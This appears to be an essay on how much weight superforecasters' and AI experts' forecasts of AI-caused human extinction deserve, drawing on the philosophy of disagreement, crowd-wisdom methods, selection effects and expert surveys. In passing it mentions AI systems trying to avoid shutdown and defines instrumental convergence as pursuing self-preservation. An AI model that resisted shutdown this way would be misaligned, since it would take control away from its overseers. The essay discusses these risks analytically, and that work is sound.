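The calculation also works backwards, from a forecast to the chance the forecaster gives the argument of being sound. In this example, a forecast of 0.38%, the superforecasters' median in the XPT, implies a chance of about 1.4%. A forecast of 3%, the AI experts' median, implies about 15%. These figures don't show what the real participants thought, because the 20% and 0.1% risks are invented. But a listener can ask a real forecaster how likely it is that the arguments they haven't read are right, and what the risk would be if they were. Someone with a good answer may deserve to keep most of their weight, at least until a better-informed forecaster comes along.

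### Evidence that one knows about but has not seen

Most forecasters know that people have written a great deal about AI risk, even if they haven't read it. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne has studied what people in this position should believe. In one of his examples, a woman holds a view about free will based on a dozen articles and a couple of books she read years ago. In a library, she finds several dozen more books on the subject, some of which argue against her view.

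Fantl (2020), reviewing Ballantyne's book *Knowing Our Limits*, explains Ballantyne's advice on controversial questions. These questions usually have a lot of evidence on both sides, so anyone who is not a serious expert has probably missed some counterevidence that they could not answer. They should become less confident unless they have a reason to dismiss that evidence, such as knowing that a tobacco company paid for the research.

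The amount of unread material can't be the whole reason for doubt, though. Hardly anyone has read most of the research on smoking and lung disease, but people have no need to doubt the link. The woman in the library has a reason for doubt because competent people have read the evidence she hasn't and disagree with her. The same is true of a forecaster who says 0.1% while knowing that informed people say 20%, and of one who says 20% without having read the sceptics. Ballantyne's advice would move the first forecast up and the second down.

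Fantl objects that someone who can't find the mistake in a clever proof that 2 = 1 should still be sure there is one, because everything else they know about numbers counts against the conclusion. He thinks people's total evidence may justify some of their controversial beliefs in the same way.

A superforecaster could similarly think that human extinction is so unlikely that something must be wrong with the argument for AI catastrophe, even if they don't know what. In the example above, a forecaster who says 0.2% has to be about 99.5% sure that the argument they haven't read is unsound. People can be practically certain that 2 is not 1, but the fact that no technology has yet caused human extinction is not nearly enough to justify that much confidence about AI, for the reasons that make the choice of reference class so difficult.

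The forecaster may still have been reasonable. In *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, Goldberg discusses thought experiments by Gilbert Harman in which evidence that a person doesn't have prevents them from knowing something. Some philosophers have used these to argue that such evidence can also make a belief unjustified, but Goldberg replies that Harman would have rejected that stronger claim. So a forecaster can be justified in saying 0.1% on the evidence they have, and a listener with more evidence can still give the forecast little weight.

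### When one forecast makes another redundant

Suppose a forecaster has read the argument, has all the evidence that a non-reader has, and uses everything correctly. The non-reader's forecast then gives the reader no reason to change their own, because it depends only on evidence the reader has already taken into account.

The same is true for an analyst who sees only the two numbers. If the reader says 20% and the non-reader says 4.1%, the analyst should say 20%, and the average of 12% would be too low. If the reader says 0.1% instead, the analyst should say 0.1%, and the average of 2.1% would be too high. The non-reader's weight in the weighting formula is zero whether the reader is a pessimist or a sceptic.

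This is the strongest form of the argument's conclusion, but it holds only if the reader has *all* of the other person's evidence. People who have studied AI risk may know less than superforecasters about how governments respond to threats or how often dramatic predictions come true.

Suppose both forecasters start at 4%, which is odds of 1 to 24. One reads an argument that multiplies the odds by five, and forecasts 17%. The other has not read it, but knows something about governments that divides the odds by four, and forecasts 1%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who had both would multiply by five and divide by four, and would forecast about 5%. An analyst who ignored the forecaster who had not read the argument would forecast 17%, more than three times too high.

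A forecaster who has missed one important argument may still deserve a good deal of weight. How much depends on what else they know, and on whether the people who have read the argument also know those other things.

### Larsen's case for ignoring superforecasters on AI

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, went further in 2026. He wrote that superforecasters' views on AI and its risks should be "basically no update", meaning that they should hardly change anyone's mind. He gave four reasons it can make sense to defer to someone, and argued that none of them applies to superforecasters.

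The first is a good track record in the exact domain in question, since people who are right about their own field often have wild views about others. Larsen thinks superforecasters have a poor record on AI, mainly because they underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on standard tests. He doubts they would have done better on real-world effects such as revenue, but he knows of no systematic forecasts that could settle the question.

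Someone may also belong to a group that has to be right about its subject. Larsen would defer to a mathematician about a surprising theorem, because mathematicians can check one another's proofs and succeed only if they are usually right. He is less willing to defer to philosophers or sociologists, whose claims are harder to check. He thinks becoming a superforecaster is a much weaker test than becoming a mathematician or a physicist.

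Larsen's third ground for trusting someone is that they keep making correct arguments about the subject and very few bad ones. A listener who has often checked their reasoning and found it sound can trust them on a point too hard to follow. Larsen had talked about AI with a few superforecasters. He found them smart and reasonable but thought they knew little about AI. The main argument he heard from them was the low base rate of extinction from new technologies, but he prefers to compare AI to a new species. He suggested that anyone who wants to defer to superforecasters should talk to one.

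Finally, it can make sense to defer to an honest person who is much more intelligent than oneself. But Larsen thinks superforecasters are no more strongly selected for intelligence than people with a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admissions test, and nobody defers to those people about AI.

Larsen's third ground bears most directly on engagement, but his evidence for it is thin, because a few conversations can't show what superforecasters in general know. A forecaster can also fail all four of his tests and still provide some information. A listener shouldn't adopt that person's forecasts, but may have reason to move a little towards them.

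How far a listener should move depends on whether the forecasters would have said something different if a catastrophe were coming. Suppose they would give a low forecast 95% of the time if no catastrophe were coming, and 90% of the time if one were. A listener who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and hears a low forecast should move only to about 19%, and Larsen would be nearly right. If they would give a low forecast only 50% of the time when a catastrophe was coming, the listener should move to about 12%. Forecasters who never look at the arguments can't respond to them, so their forecasts will tend to be low in both cases. But they may respond to other signs of danger, such as accidents or government warnings, and then their low forecasts do carry some information.

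### Expertise and the value of several signals

One reply to Larsen was that the world is very hard to predict, and people often overrate expertise in complex domains. A forecast about AI involves what the technology can do, how quickly people adopt it and how it is regulated, and nobody has a proven record on all three. A catastrophe might also involve a conflict between AI systems and governments, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of conflicts. Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for taking a stand in a field where one lacks the evidence or skills to judge. On this question, AI researchers and superforecasters may both be trespassing.

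This is a good reason to give AI experts less weight, but it doesn't make the superforecasters better informed. If neither group knows much, an analyst should be less sure of the answer and pay more attention to what each person knows.

The same critic argued that several partly independent signals are probably better than one person's inside view, even an expert's. That depends on how independent the signals are. Suppose each of 50 forecasters makes errors with a variance of 1. If their errors are unrelated, the variance of their average is 1/50, or 0.02. If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.5, the variance is 0.5 + 0.5/50 = 0.51, and adding more forecasters can't bring it below 0.5. Forecasters who have all skipped the same argument are likely to share an error, which averaging their forecasts won't remove.

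A specialist whose errors had a variance of 0.4 would then be more accurate than the 50 forecasters together, but ignoring the 50 would still be a mistake. If the specialist's errors were unrelated to theirs, the most accurate combination would give the specialist 56% of the weight and the group's average 44%. Larsen's "basically no update" would be justified only if the group were far less accurate than the specialist, or added almost nothing that the specialist doesn't know.

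The critic also warned that people in these debates often conclude from the lack of a clear expert that their own view deserves more weight. He thought this conclusion was probably right to a small extent, but that people take it much too far. If nobody can be shown to be reliable about AI, neither can the person deciding whom to trust.

Larsen had another reason for wanting less deference. When everyone adjusts towards everyone else, a group produces fewer new ideas and can end up repeating a belief that few of its members could defend. He preferred people to state their own views, even if this made their statements less accurate on average. That is a sensible rule for discussion, but someone deciding how to spend money on preventing catastrophes needs the most accurate estimate they can get. The critic suggested that people could argue for their own view but, when they act, allow for the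 chance that the outside view is right.

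## Judging forecasters without assuming the answer

The critic who preferred several independent signals to one expert's inside view also accused Larsen of circular reasoning. Larsen gives superforecasters little weight partly because he thinks they argue badly about AI. But superforecasters disagree with him about what good reasoning on AI looks like, so he is using his own beliefs to dismiss theirs.

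Anyone who discounts a forecaster for not engaging with the arguments faces the charge of assuming the answer. Even if a forecaster has not read the arguments, whether they have missed anything important depends on how good the arguments are, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

Larsen replied that the critic had misread him as saying that detailed reasoning makes base rates obsolete. He thought most of the work was in choosing the right base rate. The critic's reading was fair, since Larsen had used the word "obsoleted" about the low base rate of extinction from new technology. Larsen agreed that he was starting from his own views, but denied that this was circular. He argued that one good reason to defer to people is that they keep making correct arguments, and that a listener has to use their own judgement to tell whether the arguments are correct. Superforecasters hadn't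 given him that reason to defer to them, though they might have given him others.

This is a good reply, but lacking one reason to trust someone is not a reason to distrust them. And if Larsen judges superforecasters to be bad reasoners because they reject the comparison between AI and a new species, he can't use their bad reasoning as evidence that the comparison is right, since that would count the same point twice.

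### Setting the disputed reasoning aside

Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* defends Independence, a rule against this kind of double counting. Under this rule, people deciding how far to trust someone who disagrees with them should not rely on the reasoning behind their own view of the disputed question.

In his main example, two friends each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. They have been right equally often in the past, and both are sober and awake. One calculates $43 and the other $45. The first friend can't say "the answer is $43, so you must have made a mistake", because the other could say the same about $45. Both should become much less confident in their answers.

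In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) explains what goes wrong if people ignore this. Suppose two friends judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. One of them starts out thinking they are equally good judges, but is 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, that friend would expect to have been right about 70 times, and would conclude that they were the better judge without having checked a single result, which Elga considers absurd.

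An AI specialist can make the same mistake by counting every disagreement with a superforecaster as the superforecaster's error. The specialist can judge superforecasters more fairly on questions that have since resolved, because both sides accept those results.

Repeated disagreement can itself be evidence that someone is unreliable. In another of Christensen's examples, a person owns an almanac from a very reliable publisher. Almost all almanacs are 98% accurate, but one in a hundred is junk and gets nearly everything wrong. If a stranger's almanac contradicts the owner's on 17 facts in a row, one of the two is almost certainly junk, and the owner has good reason to think it is the stranger's. This reasoning works because the owner already trusted the publisher and the 17 facts are mostly unrelated. Disagreements about AI, however, are usually connected. Two people who disagree about whether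 AI is like a new species may disagree about 17 other things as a result, so an observer should not count these as 17 separate signs that one of them is unreliable.

Independence allows a listener to discount a forecaster for being badly informed, provided the listener can show this without assuming that the disputed arguments are right. In Christensen's own proposal, how far to move toward another person's view depends on whether that person is sincere, how well informed they are and how likely they are to have reasoned correctly.

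Elga also separates a person's information from their judgement. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain, but the listener has secretly been seeding the clouds. The listener shouldn't adopt the 5%, and shouldn't ignore the forecaster either. They should ask what the forecaster would say if told about the seeding. In symbols, a listener who fully trusts the forecaster's judgement should set

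P(rain | the forecaster's probabilities are P′) = P′(rain | X),

where X is the information that only the listener has.

Someone who respects superforecasters' judgement but thinks they lack information about AI could estimate what they would say after learning what they had missed. But how superforecasters would react to a long argument they haven't read is much harder to guess than how a weather forecaster would react to news about cloud seeding, so in practice the superforecasters have to read the argument.

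### Kelly's objection

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly thinks this approach pays too little attention to who has the better reasons. He argues against the equal weight view, on which a person should give an epistemic peer's opinion as much weight as their own. A peer is, roughly, someone equally well informed and reliable on the subject.

In Kelly's example, two people have the same evidence about some claim. One gives it a probability of 0.2, which is what the evidence supports. The other misreads the evidence and says 0.8. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that they should move equally far when only one of them made a mistake. In another case, the evidence supports 0.3, but the two people say 0.7 and 0.9. They compromise on 0.8, which is still far too high. Kelly doubts that two people can make a belief reasonable just by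 averaging their errors.

He thinks that what people should believe depends on all of their evidence, including both the original evidence and the fact that a competent person read it differently, so they should not ignore their peers.

Christensen accepts that the person who said 0.8 is still unreasonable at 0.5, because they responded properly to the disagreement but did not correct their original mistake. The person who said 0.2, however, reasoned well and then received misleading evidence, and it is reasonable to respond to such evidence when one can't tell that it is misleading.

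Kelly and Christensen disagree less about an onlooker who is about as reliable as the other two people, studies the same evidence and sees both opinions. Christensen agrees with Kelly that the onlooker should end up below 0.5, because the onlooker can read the evidence directly and one of the two opinions supports that reading. An analyst who has studied the arguments about AI can therefore use that knowledge when combining other people's forecasts. But the analyst's reading is one fallible reading among several, and it doesn't settle which forecasters are competent.

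### The flat-earther and the two experts

A flat-earther could complain that astronomers have never read the flat-earth books, and this is probably true of most astronomers. The complaint against superforecasters has the same form, so anyone who accepts one complaint and rejects the other has to explain how they differ.

Kelly holds that the flat-earther is wrong because the evidence for a round Earth is overwhelming. That is correct, but it won't help the flat-earther, who thinks the evidence points the other way, or a bystander who knows no physics.

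Independence does better at first. The flat-earther can show that astronomers haven't read the books, but can't show that the books contain good evidence without relying on the disputed reasoning. Both sides can also watch an eclipse begin when astronomers said it would, which gives the flat-earther a reason to trust astronomers without first settling the shape of the Earth.

A problem arises if the flat-earther disputes the eclipse records too. Christensen describes a man in an aluminium foil hat who believes that nearly everyone is deluded. If people had to move their views towards those of anyone they couldn't prove less reliable from common ground, he could force them to doubt almost everything, because he accepts almost nothing they could use as proof. Christensen therefore suggests that people should change their views only insofar as they have independent reasons to think the other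 person is equally reliable. This lets everyone else ignore the man, but unfortunately it also lets him ignore them. Christensen (2018) acknowledges that principles of this kind face apparent counterexamples.

Superforecasters and AI specialists both accept scored forecasts and published experiments as evidence, so neither side can reasonably claim to have no neutral way to judge the other.

The flat-earth case also suggests a way to value unread material before deciding whether it is right, which is to look at how often it changes the minds of competent readers who had no stake in the answer. Flat-earth books rarely persuade physicists. The arguments about AI have persuaded some capable people and left others unmoved, which makes them worth reading but doesn't show that they are correct. The comparison is unfair if readers chose the material because they already found it plausible.

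Suppose two AI researchers have read the same papers and have equally good track records, but one gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance and the other gives it 20%. Neither can discount the other's forecast for lack of reading. If each regards the other as a peer, the equal weight view implies that they should meet somewhere in the middle, but it doesn't specify where. Averaging their probabilities gives 10.5%, and averaging their log-odds gives about 4.8%.

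Kelly would say that whoever read the evidence correctly should change their view less. That may be true, but it doesn't help the two researchers in practice, because each believes they read it correctly.

The equal weight view also has a loophole, because it lets people discount opponents who disagree with them on related questions. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion, however clever and well informed Beth is. Elga thinks this is legitimate. He argues that if Ann set the related questions aside too, she would have no definite opinion of Beth's reliability.

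AI researchers could use the same reasoning to dismiss each other. They often disagree about whether AI systems will develop their own goals and how quickly the systems will improve, so each could refuse to treat the others as peers. Elga accepts that, in practice, his view leads people to defer most to those who already agree with them on related matters. Christensen isn't sure that Ann would have no basis left for judging Beth, since she would still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. Christensen has the better case, at least for AI. If a researcher's only objection to a colleague is their opinions about AI, that is a poor reason to give the colleague no weight.

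Someone who is extremely sure of their method can sometimes keep their view without breaking Independence. If one of the friends at the restaurant had checked the sum several times on paper and on a calculator, they could reasonably suspect that the other was joking or unwell. Their reason would be that calculators are reliable, not that the answer is $43. Astronomers can make a similar argument against flat-earthers. But no method of forecasting human extinction has proved nearly that reliable.

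### How a layperson can choose between experts

All of this assumes that the person judging knows something about the subject. Often they don't. As Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out, people lack the time, and often the ability, to become experts in more than a few fields. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what evidence a layperson can use when two experts disagree. He gives five kinds:

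1. the arguments that the experts make for their own views and against each other's
2. whether other experts agree with them
3. what people who assess experts think of them, including their degrees and professional standing
4. their interests and biases
5. their past record

A layperson who can't follow the arguments can still watch how two experts handle objections. If one answers every point and the other keeps changing the subject, that is some evidence that the first knows more. But a fluent speaker may just be good at debating, and someone who has argued about AI risk for ten years will probably sound more prepared than a superforecaster who first looked at it last month, whoever is right.

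Goldman warns against judging a view by how many people hold it. Suppose a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever the guru believes. They would agree just as readily if the guru were wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. The principle needs care because, if followers are good at choosing whom to follow, their choice is some evidence that the person they chose is reliable. Superforecasters who copy their group's median may therefore still add a little information, provided they had good grounds for trusting the group.

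Forecasters' interests are hard to use in the AI dispute because they favor different conclusions. A person who works on preventing AI catastrophes may lose funding if people stop worrying about them, while an employee of an AI company may lose money if regulators become concerned. A layperson can notice these interests without taking a side on AI, but a forecaster's motive for holding a view doesn't show that the view is wrong.

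Goldman thinks past records may be the layperson's best evidence for deciding which experts to trust. Most people can't calculate when an eclipse will happen, but anyone can check a prediction by looking up on the day. Records help little with extinction, because nobody can check those forecasts in the same way, and superforecasters and domain experts have done about equally well overall on the short-run questions that have resolved.

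A good record also has to be in the relevant field. Ballantyne's paper *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) discusses Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later went outside his field to claim that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the idea and rejected it.

Some questions need evidence and skills from several fields at once, and Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions. Whether AI will cause human extinction is one of them, so AI researchers and superforecasters may both be trespassing outside their own fields when they answer it. Trespassers can defend themselves by showing that their skills carry over to the new field. Superforecasters might say this about their calibration, and AI researchers about their understanding of how the systems work. Both claims are reasonable, but both need evidence from questions outside the field where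 the person earned their reputation.

### When an argument replaces authority

Some people think that a listener who has heard the arguments can stop worrying about who is an expert. Yudkowsky made the case for this in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks and give no reasons, it makes sense to believe the geologist. But experts are usually right because they usually have good reasons. Once the listener has the reasons, the speaker's reputation should matter much less. In the ideal case,

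P(claim | argument and speaker) = P(claim | argument).

If this held for AI, people could read the arguments and make up their own minds, so they wouldn't need to decide how much weight superforecasters deserve.

Finding an argument convincing is a good reason to discount an expert who rejects it only if the listener can tell whether such arguments are sound. Suppose a listener starts out undecided about an argument, then reads it and is convinced. An expert who judges such arguments correctly 90% of the time reads it too and says it is unsound, and the two people's errors are independent. If the listener is right only 60% of the time, the odds that the argument is sound are 1.5 ÷ 9, a probability of about 14%, so the listener should mostly trust the expert. If the listener is right 99% of the time, the odds are 99 ÷ 9, a probability of about 92%, and the listener can mostly trust their own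 judgment.

Yudkowsky also recognised that a good authority is more likely to know about any evidence against the claim, and that a listener can't make up for this just by understanding the argument they were given.

### Can forecasters state the other side's case?

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to check understanding without deciding who is right. He was responding to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals can explain conservative views accurately but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. In Caplan's "ideological Turing test", one person pretends to be a liberal in a chat room with five real liberals. Other liberals question all six for an hour and then vote on who is the impostor. The organisers then run the same test in the other direction.

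If the judges can't tell the impostor from the others, the impostor should get about a sixth of the votes. A single judge who picks the wrong person proves very little, since a random guess would be wrong five times out of six. The organisers need many judges, and preferably several impostors.

For AI, superforecasters could write the strongest case they can for expecting a catastrophe, and specialists could try to pick it out from cases written by people who do expect one. Concerned specialists would also have to write the sceptical case. The judges would not know who wrote what, so they couldn't fail someone for being on the other side. Live questioning would be safer than essays, because an AI system could write an essay for the person being tested. FRI's 2023 study did something simpler, and its two groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

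Asking people to state the arguments is a good test of engagement, because they can pass without being persuaded. A concerned specialist who has never understood the case for base rates would fail just as easily as a superforecaster who has never understood the case for alarm.

Testing whether forecasters can imitate the other side can't show whose forecast is more accurate. An astronomer could probably learn to imitate a flat-earther in an evening, but neither success nor failure would change how reliable the astronomer is about the Earth. A low score should reduce a forecaster's weight only if there is a separate reason to think that the arguments they couldn't state contain evidence. The test removes the need to guess who has understood the arguments, but someone still has to decide which arguments are worth understanding.

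### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, tried to find well-informed minorities without identifying the experts in advance. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask everyone for their answer.
2. Ask everyone to predict what share of the group will give each answer.
3. Average the predictions.
4. Choose the answer that is more popular than the group predicted.

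Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous. People who know the right answer tend to expect others to get it wrong, while those who say yes expect most people to agree with them.

Suppose 60% of a group say yes and 40% say no. Those who say yes predict on average that 85% of the group will say yes, and those who say no predict 75%. The average prediction is

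0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 75% = 81%.

The group expected 19% of people to say "no", but 40% did. The method picks "no" because it was more popular than expected. That answer is correct, even though 60% said "yes".

The researchers tested the method on questions about state capitals, general knowledge and artwork prices, and on dermatologists' judgements of whether skin lesions were cancerous. It made about 21% fewer errors than a simple majority vote. They also proved that it finds the best answer under certain assumptions, including that people answer honestly and reason correctly about how others with different information will vote.

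The method might show whether people who worry about an AI catastrophe are a well-informed minority, but it can go wrong when a group is very small. These people usually know that others don't share their worry, much like the people who know about Harrisburg, but members of almost any fringe group also know that they are in a minority. Suppose 3% of respondents say the Earth is flat, and the average prediction was that 2% would. "Flat" is then surprisingly popular, so the method picks it. With such small shares, slightly misjudging the number of flat-earthers is enough to reverse the answer.

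The method also needs a question with a definite answer. If researchers ask whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, people who put the chance at 20% and people who put it at 0.1% will both answer no. The researchers could instead ask whether the risk is above 5%. Respondents would then have to guess how many others think so, and their guesses would depend on who they thought was taking part. A sceptic who thinks the other respondents are AI safety researchers will predict a much higher share of yes answers than one who thinks they are members of the general public.

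In the published tests, researchers could check the results against known answers, such as a list of capitals or doctors' findings on whether a lesion was cancerous. They have no such answer for a question about extinction by 2100, and there may be no minority who knows it either. Researchers could test whether the method beats the median forecast on short-run questions about AI. Success would be encouraging, but people who know how quickly AI systems will improve on a test may have no special knowledge of whether those systems will kill everyone.

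## Who chooses to study the arguments

A layperson who can't judge the arguments about AI might ask what people who have studied them think. Many of those people are worried, but their worry may be weaker evidence than it seems, because people seldom spend months on an argument unless a summary of it already seemed plausible to them. Their agreement may therefore be a selection effect, reflecting who chose to study the arguments more than what they learned from them.

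This pattern can appear even when an argument has no merit. Suppose 1,000 people hear a short summary of such an argument, and 100 of them find it plausible. Half of those 100 then study it in detail, but only 2% of the other 900 do, and studying it changes nobody's mind. Those who studied it are 50 believers and 18 non-believers, so about 74% of them believe it, compared with 10% of everyone who heard the summary.

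Among people who hear the argument, the odds of belief are 1 to 9. Believers are 25 times as likely as nonbelievers to study it, so the odds among those who study it are 25 to 9. Each later step can raise the odds further. If believers who have studied the argument are ten times as likely to take a job in the field as nonbelievers who have studied it, the odds among professionals are 250 to 9, and about 97% of them are believers.

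Selection can even hide the fact that studying an argument makes people less likely to believe it. If ten of the 50 believers changed their minds and nobody was converted, 40 of the 68 would still believe the argument. An observer who compared that 59% with the original 10% would think the details were persuasive.

The example shows that the 74% is almost no evidence for or against the argument. It doesn't show that anyone's argument is bad, because a sound argument could attract the same kind of readers. The best evidence comes from the 18 people who studied the argument even though the summary had not impressed them. If 12 of them had ended up convinced, that would be useful evidence in the argument's favor.

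### Advocates write most of the arguments

People who believe in a danger may spend years improving the case for it, while most people who doubt it work on other things. A careful reply to a long argument takes weeks, and someone who thinks the argument is silly has little reason to write one. Newcomers can therefore find a polished case for the danger and few answers to it, even if good answers exist that nobody has written down.

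In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he reposted in 2019, Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, when he was young. He thought it was obviously correct. Then he thought the same of the rebuttals, and of the replies to the rebuttals. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. They variously traced the story of Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and a meteor strike.

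If four incompatible theories all convince a reader, at least three of them are false. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He decided to believe the archaeology professors and ignore any new argument on the subject, however good it sounded.

A convincing argument should count for less if it was selected from many attempts. Suppose an attempt to argue for a true conclusion is convincing 20% of the time, and an attempt to argue for a false one is convincing 5% of the time. If someone makes one attempt and it is convincing, a reader's odds that the conclusion is true should rise fourfold. But if advocates make 50 independent attempts and publish the best, they are almost certain to have a convincing argument when the conclusion is true, and they have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of having one when it is false. The reader's odds should then rise by a factor of only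 about 1.08. A reader who started at 4% would move to 14% in the first case and 4.3% in the second.

This exaggerates the problem for AI. Real attempts are not independent, and a reader can check an argument's premises instead of relying on whether it feels convincing. Experimental results are also harder to polish than prose, although researchers still choose which ones to publish. Sceptics have also written some replies. Hanson has argued with Yudkowsky for years, and Good Judgment has published superforecasters' reviews of Carlsmith's report.

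### Theology, homeopathy and hand-washing

In many subjects, some sound and some not, most of the people who choose to study the arguments already believe the conclusions. If this selection were a reason to reject a conclusion, it would be a reason to reject the conclusions of all these subjects, including the sound ones.

Most people who devote their lives to theology probably believed in God before they started. Muslim and Hindu theologians have studied just as hard as Christian ones, and the three groups' conclusions can't all be true. An atheist who has never read Thomas Aquinas can therefore reasonably say that the agreement of Christian theologians is weak evidence for Christianity, though that doesn't show that God doesn't exist.

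Homeopaths know the homeopathic literature much better than most chemists do. But people who already find homeopathy plausible are more likely to study it, which helps explain why homeopaths agree with one another. Chemists have a separate reason to think homeopaths are probably wrong. Homeopaths prepare a common strength, 30C, by diluting a substance a hundredfold thirty times, which is a factor of 10⁶⁰. A mole of a substance contains only about 6 × 10²³ molecules, so there is practically no chance that even one remains.

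In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis warned colleagues in Vienna that doctors were carrying deadly matter from the autopsy room to women in childbirth. Many doctors rejected the idea. His early supporters included friends and former students, so a critic could have dismissed them as self-selected. But deaths on his ward fell sharply after he made doctors wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and a sceptic could have checked that without mastering his theory.

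The objection applies about equally to all three subjects, so it can't help anyone decide which of them to believe. It only removes the apparent evidence from the number of people who agree. Even that can go too far, since agreement about climate change also rises with expertise, and few people would attribute that to selection alone.

### Rejecting a case unread

Nobody has time to read every argument, so everyone rejects most of them unread. The chemist has a good reason to do this, because there is strong evidence against the conclusion, whatever the details of the argument. Sceptics about AI don't have as strong a reason, because no known law of nature rules out an AI catastrophe.

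Alexander had a different reason for discounting arguments about ancient history. He couldn't tell good ones from bad ones, so finding one convincing gave him no information. On most subjects he trusts his own reasoning. He could also defer to historians, who largely agree about the Bronze Age. A forecaster who gives up on judging the arguments about AI has no consensus to adopt, because the experts disagree.

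Medicine has a partial solution. Alexander describes doctors who ignore a new finding, however plausible, until it has held up in repeated studies, and institutions that review those studies and recommend what to conclude. Doctors can wait because researchers will eventually do the studies. Researchers can't run a trial of human extinction, but they can test some of the claims that the arguments rely on, such as whether AI systems try to avoid shutdown.

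The size of a threatened loss can't in general create a duty to read, as some people think it does, because anyone could then claim attention by inventing a bigger catastrophe. In the thought experiment Pascal's Mugging, a stranger threatens to cause immense harm unless the victim hands over some money. The victim thinks the threat is almost certainly empty, but a tiny probability multiplied by a large enough loss still seems to justify paying. Alexander has never heard a coherent argument against this reasoning, but he has also never met anyone who lives by it.

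Declining to read the arguments is easy to justify, but it isn't grounds for much confidence in a forecast. Alexander writes that he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that a new theory of the Bronze Age might be right. His own reasoning doesn't support that. If true and false arguments sound equally convincing, hearing one should leave the listener's probability unchanged, not lower it to zero. Forecasters who won't read the case for an AI catastrophe can keep their existing probability if it already allowed for the chance that the people making the case are right.

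Alexander recognises that rejecting cases unread also has a drawback. He thinks people who follow arguments wherever they lead are more likely to become Velikovskians or terrorists, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody believes is wrong. The selection objection makes this drawback worse. If most people refuse to read a warning, and also ignore those who did read it because they were self-selected, then even a sound warning could persuade them only through a result like the one on Semmelweis's ward, not through argument.

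### Sceptics are self-selected too

In the worked example, 932 people never studied the argument, and about 95% of them don't believe it. Their agreement with each other is no better as evidence than agreement among the 68 who studied it. They were going by a first impression, which would have been the same if the argument had been sound.

People who build AI systems are also a selected group, since someone who expects AI to kill everyone may refuse to work on it. A person who publishes a criticism of AI-risk arguments probably doubted them before reading them closely. So people who discount the worried specialists because of selection should also discount the sceptics in either group.

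Superforecasters earned that title by forecasting other subjects, so their opinions about AI had little to do with it. This makes their low forecasts harder to dismiss as a product of selection. But they might still change those forecasts if they studied the arguments closely, and the superforecasters who choose to study AI may differ from those who don't.

### Are people who have thought more about AI more worried?

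In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues the year before, and asked them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a median of 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it.

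The researchers warned that people may think a lot about the subject because they are concerned. The difference is also no larger than the effect of wording. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives a median of 5% when the question was about AI advances causing the catastrophe, and 10% when it was about human inability to control AI causing it. Human inability to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause the catastrophe, so it can't be the more likely cause.

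The published figures conflict on another of the survey's questions, which asked about the long-run effect of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues report that 71% of those who had thought more put the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. But they also report a median of 5% for both groups. If 71% of a group gave answers above 10%, its median must be above 10% too, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

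Any such comparison also depends on who took part. Only 15% of those contacted replied, but AI Impacts kept its invitation vague so that the subject would not attract or repel people, and its checks found no large response bias. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Their attendees have presumably thought a lot about AI's effects on society. If they worry less about extinction than about present harms, including them would have narrowed the gap between 9% and 5%.

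### Field's survey of AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to measure what people know, which a question about how much they have thought doesn't reveal. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The others included about 100 PhD students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the survey. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

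Participants rated their knowledge of eight terms on a five-point scale, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four terms came from ordinary machine learning, such as logistic regression. The other four came from AI safety:

- the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests
- scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems that become more capable than people
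- instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation
- coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed

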